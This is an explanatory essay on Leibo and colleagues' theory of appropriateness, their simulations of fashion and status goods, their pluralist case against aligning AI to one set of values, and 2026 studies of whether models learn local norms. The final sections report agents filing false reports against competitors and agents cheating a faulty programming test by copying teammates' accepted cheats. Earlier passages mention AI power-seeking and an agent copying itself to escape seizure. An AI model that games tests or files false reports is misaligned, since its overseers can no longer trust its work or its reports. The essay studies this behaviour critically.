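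Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the way the brain is thought to move memories from the hippocampus, which records new episodes, into the neocortex. They expect implicit norms to change through practice and hardly at all through argument. This would explain why people who hear about a family eating its dead pet dog may still call it wrong after they run out of reasons. The two kinds of norm can also conflict. On a road with a 65 mph limit where everyone drives at 75, a driver may obey the sign one day and follow the traffic the next.

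In this account, deliberation is a long chain of text passing through the workspace, so distractions should disrupt it but leave implicit norms alone. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla in which people given an extra mental task kept their moral judgments but stopped rationalising them. This result fits the account, but it also fits the familiar idea of a fast, intuitive system and a slow, reflective one. Cases where thinking harder makes people more biased are better evidence for a single mechanism. In studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were good with numbers could use that skill to explain away data on gun control that went against their politics. A chain of text that starts from a political identity can easily lead to a defence of that identity, whereas a reflective system that exists to correct mistakes should have made people less biased.

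### The dispute with rational-choice theory

In rational-choice theory, people (or the processes that shape their habits) maximise some reward or utility. In the most familiar version, people list their options, work out the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. The modeller has to specify what people value before running the model. In the berry experiment, for instance, the programmers decided how much reward an agent got for hitting a marked one. Leibo and colleagues object that small changes to such numbers can change the result, and that there is rarely a good way to choose them for real life. They cite that experiment, and other reward-based work by members of their own group, as examples of the approach they are departing from.

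They first argue that pattern completion can reproduce any behaviour that a reward can explain. For example, if the workspace contains the sentence "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits", a good enough network will continue with whatever maximises profits. A theory can therefore describe how people respond to incentives without assuming a built-in reward. They then argue that if two theories explain the same facts, the one with fewer assumptions is better, and theirs has no reward function to specify.

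They add that their theory explains where tastes come from. Someone with many happy memories of 16th-century Mongolian folk music will draw on them to answer "What kind of person am I?", and so will choose to listen to more of it. A simple reward theory has to take the taste as given. More elaborate ones let preferences change, but in the 2024 paper Leibo and his co-authors compare the additions to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers used to rescue Ptolemy's model of the planets.

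Calculating expected value then becomes one more local norm. Economists do it because they were taught to, and because a journal may reject a paper that doesn't. Experts elsewhere manage without it. The Hadza of Tanzania make bows good enough to supply most of the meat in their diet, yet a study found that expert bow makers were unaware of some of the design's trade-offs, and many justified their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that people can be skilled without an accurate theory of what they are doing, but weaker evidence that they don't learn from reward, because learning a habit through trial and error doesn't require such a theory either.

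None of the following objections comes from a published critic. The most obvious is that it is strange to call a mind pre-trained on a whole culture a simple assumption. The prisoner's dilemma needs only four payoffs, while a language model has billions of weights and learned from text that already describes many of the norms the theory is supposed to explain. Modellers also choose the network, the memories and the questions, which come from outside the model just as a reward does. The 2024 paper partly answers this by arguing that a reward-based model of realistic social life would also need a network full of common sense, so dropping the reward still leaves fewer assumptions. This seems right when the rival model tries to explain as much, but it doesn't help against small models meant to explain one thing with very few assumptions.

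Leibo and colleagues concede that they have less to say about how culture began, or how individuals think before they acquire it. This weakens the argument from simplicity. Infants and animals learn from pleasure and pain without absorbing a culture, so a complete account may need reward as well as pattern completion. They also concede in the 2024 paper that the theory suggests no obvious role for dopamine, a brain chemical whose role reward theories explain rather well.

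It is also hard to say what would refute the theory. A network that can imitate any way of making decisions can fit nearly any behaviour, and the 2024 paper accepts that both approaches are general enough to account for all the facts. The narrower claims are easier to test. Newcomers who see others being sanctioned should adopt the local norms, and a good argument should rarely overturn a long-practised implicit norm overnight. More precedent should also make a behaviour more likely, but this looks doubtful for fashion, where some people drop a style because everyone else has taken it up. One could reply that they are following a norm of standing out, but if that sort of reply is always available, the claim doesn't rule out much.

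### First dates and handbags

Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), with Leibo as last author, simulate fashion in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*. They propose that things become status symbols because people see them on others and hear them admired. This differs from costly signalling, a standard explanation of luxury goods, in which an expensive watch shows that its owner is rich because poor people can't afford one.

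They used Concordia to simulate 50 residents of Los Angeles, run by the language model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and guided by the three questions about appropriateness. The agents' cash ranged from a few hundred dollars to over 100,000. On each of five days, the agents traded for five rounds in a market that sold food, gadgets, clothing and accessories, then experienced some events from daily life and went on a first date with a new partner. Each agent was told one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the two talked for 80 turns. In the comparison condition, the agents only traded. Some versions of the experiment held prices at their starting level or replaced real brands with invented ones, such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag". The table shows how much of the agents' buying and bidding was for status goods, averaged over ten runs.

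| Condition | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates clearly increased the demand for status goods. Demand for the Labubu, a collectible doll, even rose with its price. A 1% increase in price went with a 1.45% increase in demand, whereas the same increase in the price of food went with a fall in demand of about 3%. Economists use the term "Veblen good" for something people want more as its price rises.

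Cross and colleagues argue from the fixed-price result that demand caused the high prices, not the reverse. The experiment shows that demand doesn't depend on rising prices. But a Chanel handbag was still expensive at its starting price, so buying one was still a costly signal, and buyers could afford more of them than when prices were rising. Similarly, the invented brands rule out memories of particular names, but the prices and advertising text still resembled those of real luxury goods, and the model could still draw on what it had learned about luxury handbags.

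The larger difficulty is that rational-choice theory predicts much the same thing, since someone with a first date every evening has a good reason to buy nice clothes. A condition with dates where nobody's clothes are described, or where everyone dresses plainly, would help separate imitation from a wish to impress.

The real Labubu craze took off in 2025, after the model's main training data ended, and Cross and colleagues count this in the simulation's favour. But they already knew about the craze when they put the doll on the simulated market, and in the run they describe, a Beanie Baby meant as a cheap substitute went from $9 to $200. The most expensive status good also varied from run to run. They leave forecasting new trends to future work.

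In a further experiment, they added "influencers" on the sixth day to call mainstream luxury inauthentic and praise newly introduced goods. With hipster influencers, a vintage film camera attracted 54 bids on the tenth day of one run, far more than anything else. With streetwear influencers, demand for hipster goods stayed flat and designer trainers sold for up to $3,400. The Chanel handbag kept its value in both cases. Cross and colleagues suggest that the agents' older memories of people admiring it offset the new criticism, as one would expect if precedent accumulates.

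Social life also changed choices unrelated to shopping. Agents chose to repost a political outrage video 42% of the time, compared with 29% without it, and chose a large public donation over a small anonymous one or none 35% of the time, compared with 26%. Agents given personas from Kerala in India mostly took cow's milk in their coffee, while the Los Angeles agents favoured oat milk or black coffee. The Kerala agents also chose green for their social media banners more than 70% of the time, and even more often when they had dates. Cross and colleagues note that language models give less varied answers than people and inherit biases from their training data. They checked the coffee result against a survey of Indian coffee drinkers but report no such check for the banners, so the preference for green may come from the model rather than reflect real preferences in Kerala.

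## The argument against aligning AI to one set of values

If most norms rest on precedent, and every community has its own, it isn't obvious which "human values" an AI system should be aligned with. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argued that developers should stop looking for a single set. They also posted a version on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. They borrowed their main image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was less like seeing a deep truth more clearly than like "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt". Their argument goes roughly like this:

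1. Much thinking about alignment assumes that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree on one ethics. Leibo and colleagues call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence.
2. The axiom is optional, because one can build a coherent approach to AI safety without it.
3. It is also doubtful, because many disagreements survive education, information and time to think.
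4. People who disagree deeply manage to live together anyway, through norms and through institutions such as courts and legislatures.
5. Nobody can specify human values perfectly, so some misalignment will remain in powerful AI systems, and societies must keep it from causing violent conflict.
6. So instead of "How do we align AI with human values?", the question should be "How can we live together?"

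The second premise rests on a comparison with geometry. Euclid's parallel axiom gives the geometry of a flat plane. If parallel lines converge instead, the result is elliptic geometry, which suits a sphere, and if they diverge, the result is hyperbolic geometry. All three are consistent, and the surface determines which one to use. But mathematicians proved that Euclid's axiom could be replaced, whereas Leibo and colleagues only "suspect" that the axiom they discuss can be.

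The evidence for the third premise is weaker than it looks. The axiom is about ideal conditions, which nobody has ever observed, so real disagreements that persist despite education don't refute it. They do show that people won't settle their differences before companies deploy powerful AI. That may be enough for the argument, since a plan that depends on agreement is a bad one if agreement comes too late.

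### What people would want if they knew more

Leibo and colleagues argue mainly against coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to aim a powerful AI at what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. They consider the proposal a case of "mistake theory", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the view that people disagree because some of them have made an error. They prefer a version of "conflict theory", in which people disagree because their interests and ways of life differ.

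One forum commenter objected that Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and wouldn't force them to agree. Leibo replied that someone has to build the system, and will judge from inside one culture where people agree. To people outside that culture, this would look just like imposed agreement. People also find it hard to tell which of their own culture's rules are important and which are silly. This is a fair worry about any real attempt, but it applies to Leibo's alternative too, because someone has to decide how far each community may go.

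The fifth premise concerns what Leibo and colleagues call the "specification gap", the difference between what people actually want and the simplified goal or rule that developers can encode. They treat the possibility that an AI might seek power as one case of a more general danger, that some person, company or AI gains enough power to overwhelm everyone else. To prevent this, they propose having many centres of authority that keep one another in check. They also point out that AI safety is itself a social dilemma, because everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, including those who leave the expensive precautions to others.

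### One assistant, two communities

The paper has four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: the system knows a lot about its situation, such as where it is, who is present and what roles they have.
- Community customization: each community shapes the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval. (In the forum version, Leibo and colleagues call this "dynamic adaptation".)
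- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have a say over different things.

Suppose two housing co-operatives use the same assistant. In Ash House, residents think that everyone should know who isn't pulling their weight. In Beech House, they think it is cruel to shame people in public. Someone in each house's group chat asks who skipped their cleaning shift. In this invented example, the principles would work like this:

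| Principle | Ash House | Beech House |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | The assistant knows it is in the Ash House group chat | It knows it is in the Beech House group chat, where the people who skipped their shift will see the answer |
| Community customization | Residents have told it to post names, so it does | Residents have told it to keep names private, so it messages each person separately |
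| Continual adaptation | Residents object when it names someone who was in hospital, so it stops naming people who are ill | Residents like a general reminder it posted, so it posts more of them |
| Polycentric governance | The house decides about names, but the developer forbids posting medical details | The house decides about names, but privacy law lets residents see what the assistant has recorded about them |

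An assistant that had to behave identically in both houses would probably just ask everyone to remember their shifts. Leibo and colleagues think chatbots are often bland because they face the same constraint. A developer who doesn't know whether the user is in a library or a casino has to make the chatbot behave suitably for a library. They don't object to using one general model, as long as its provider keeps the basic safety limits and others adapt it to each setting. They acknowledge that contextual grounding needs a lot of personal data, and suggest precautions such as processing it on the user's own device.

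The principles are less helpful where communities meet. If the two houses share a laundry room and a group chat about it, the assistant can't follow both houses' norms in that chat. Leibo and colleagues expect such clashes (their example is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding) and would leave them to negotiation, courts and compromise. People already handle clashes this way, but a developer still needs to know what the assistant should do in the meantime.

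Sanctions also require someone who can be held responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sanction. Maritime law has long had a similar problem with shipowners who are far away or hidden behind shell companies, so it lets courts seize and sell the ship. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide and assign as needed, without first deciding whether the recipient is conscious. An ownerless agent could be liable for damages without being able to vote. For New Zealand's Whanganui River, a legal person since 2017, personhood instead means that people have duties towards it, because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. In terms of appropriateness,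 something is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to treat it as having rights and responsibilities. The comparison with ships is limited, though, because an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court could seize it.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Societal and technological progress* doubted that many people hold the view it attacks. The commenter wrote that most people worried about extinction want an AI's goals to match human goals, and aren't trying to discover an objective morality. The commenter also quoted Yudkowsky as saying he would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors. Leibo replied that people may say they distinguish human goals from objective morality but still treat them as the same thing, because ideas like extrapolated volition encourage it. He thinks some individuals have sorted this out, but that the field as a whole has a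 blind spot.

This reply isn't very convincing. A company can train a model to obey its users without having an opinion on whether those users would agree with each other after long reflection. People don't need a shared ethics to prevent extinction either, although Leibo and colleagues are right that they will disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it.

Other researchers are also moving away from a single alignment target. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes a shift from one "human preference" towards goals that allow for legitimate disagreement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a model can present a range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards one perspective, or reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. Community customization is close to the second, except that a community steers the model and others set limits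 on how it does so.

Some decisions still need a single answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), which is not a response to Leibo, gives as examples a shared safety policy and a model's constitution, the written principles that guide its behaviour. Leibo and colleagues also need a single answer on basic safety limits, which they want the provider of the base model to maintain for everyone. The public can help write these shared rules. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, developers took principles from public deliberation, and the resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests.

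Another commenter, who expected superhuman AI before 2028, thought this "pleasant talk of how to make chatbots polite" was beside the point. Leibo answered that rudeness is only what inappropriate behaviour looks like today, and that the possible harm will grow as people give AI more authority. He thinks lessons from moderating chatbots will carry over to more powerful systems. The commenter had also quoted the 2024 paper's prediction that AI-only societies are unlikely on Earth, and Leibo conceded that this prediction doesn't really follow from the theory.

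It is harder to say what happens once nobody can punish an AI any more. Leibo and colleagues call for decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but don't say how to build them. Their theory also suggests that an AI might keep following implicit norms with nobody left to enforce them, as most people do when alone, because these norms work by habit. That would depend on whether training gave the AI the right habits, and a commenter observed that this isn't very different from giving it a bare minimum of human values.

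The same discussion touched on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Leibo said that part of the argument, the idea that preferences come from experience (as with the taste for Mongolian folk music), amounts to "rejecting a strong version of it". But explaining where goals come from gives little reassurance about which goals a clever AI will have, because an AI with an unfortunate training history could be very intelligent and still have terrible goals.

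Another commenter liked the quilt but thought some practices were "just moral atrocities full stop", to be opposed even where a community considers them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues do accept limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, but they defend these as practical rules that protect pluralism, not as timeless truths. But a society can be both stable and deeply unjust. The personhood paper notes that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as legal persons. The theory can explain how reformers change such norms, and it allows that demanding reform may itself be normative. But it gives no basis for calling the reformers right except the standards of some community. A pragmatist like Rorty would reply that nobody has any other basis. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it doesn't much help a developer decide which local norms to refuse.

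Leibo and colleagues go furthest when they reject, "in important ways", the distinction between fact and opinion. They argue that norms determine what counts as good evidence, and that these norms vary between cultures, like other norms. A commenter pointed out that biology also shapes people's values, and gave fetal alcohol syndrome as an example. Leibo agreed that the syndrome's effect on emotions is "true in the sense that you can measure it", and added that the only way to judge a theory is by whether it is useful.

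It is hard to see how usefulness can replace truth here. In the experiment with silly rules, only one of the taboo berries was poisonous, whatever the agents had learned to punish. Leibo and colleagues themselves rely on facts when they cite studies as evidence that disagreement persists. In practice they soften the claim by separating disputes that better information could resolve from those it couldn't. Their argument doesn't need the claim, because one can doubt that people will ever agree on ethics and still expect them to agree on which berries are poisonous.

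### Can current models learn local norms?

Three studies from 2026 are relevant to whether the design principles could work. None tests Leibo's proposal, so applying their results to it is an inference.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a language model into a small simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. One of the 50 rules might forbid using a certain door, and another might require people to queue in a zigzag. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule, then has to run errands in the community without breaking it.

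The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without any violations in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. The models learned mainly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong idea of the rule while other agents acted against that idea 173 times without being punished, and gave it up only after being punished itself. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, which raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to at most 13.7% and hardly improved its learning from others.

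This favours community customization over continual adaptation. The assistant in Beech House would do much better if residents wrote down their rule about names than if it had to infer the rule from their reactions, especially since real disapproval is rarely as clear as a red cross. This is also a slight problem for the theory of appropriateness, which holds that people work much like language models. Most of the human participants said they relied at least partly on watching others, which the models were bad at.

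A second problem with continual adaptation is that people and agents can disapprove dishonestly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another for breaking rules. The agents sold products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half of them were "bad", in one version only because the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code. At first, any report removed its target from the game. On social media and among the chatbots, the agents trained this way filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing hurt them too.

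Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score. If a small language model has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how severely false reports count. Everyone starts at 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with ten true reports and ten false ones falls to about 7%, whereas a system that weighted all reports equally would leave it at 52%. Reports from agents with low scores soon stop triggering checks. Of the five systems tested, this one came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. It is a small example of what Leibo and colleagues ask for, since the more an agent abuses the system, the less influence it has. But it depends on a central checker with one list of rules. Ash House and Beech House would need different lists, and a clever agent might learn to fool the checker.

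The local norm may itself be bad. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Vaid told them not to cheat, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4% when they saw only honest work.

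According to Vaid, the accepted work showed agents what the group tolerated, much as people break rules more often after seeing others do so. The theory of appropriateness predicts this too, because precedent and approval should both make an action more likely. But 59 of 172 agents copied the cheat even after an AI reviewer had rejected it, so they may have copied it partly because it showed them how to pass the test. Copying a cheat helps an agent finish its task, while obeying an arbitrary rule gets in the way. That may also be why these agents copied their teammates so readily when the models in NormGym learned so little from others.

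There is a serious risk that an assistant that adapts to its surroundings could learn what its group gets away with and ignore what the people responsible for it have asked for. Enforcement by other agents helps only partly. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% cheated if the system had given no verdict on the earlier cheat, but 82% cheated if the system had accepted it. The weakest entries in the Concordia contest were also poor at discouraging bad behaviour. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, including Leibo, in which agents told their group about cheating but had no means of stopping it.

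Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. If training is the reason, protecting a community against bad local norms depends partly on aligning individual models, which Leibo and colleagues regard as the smaller part of the challenge.
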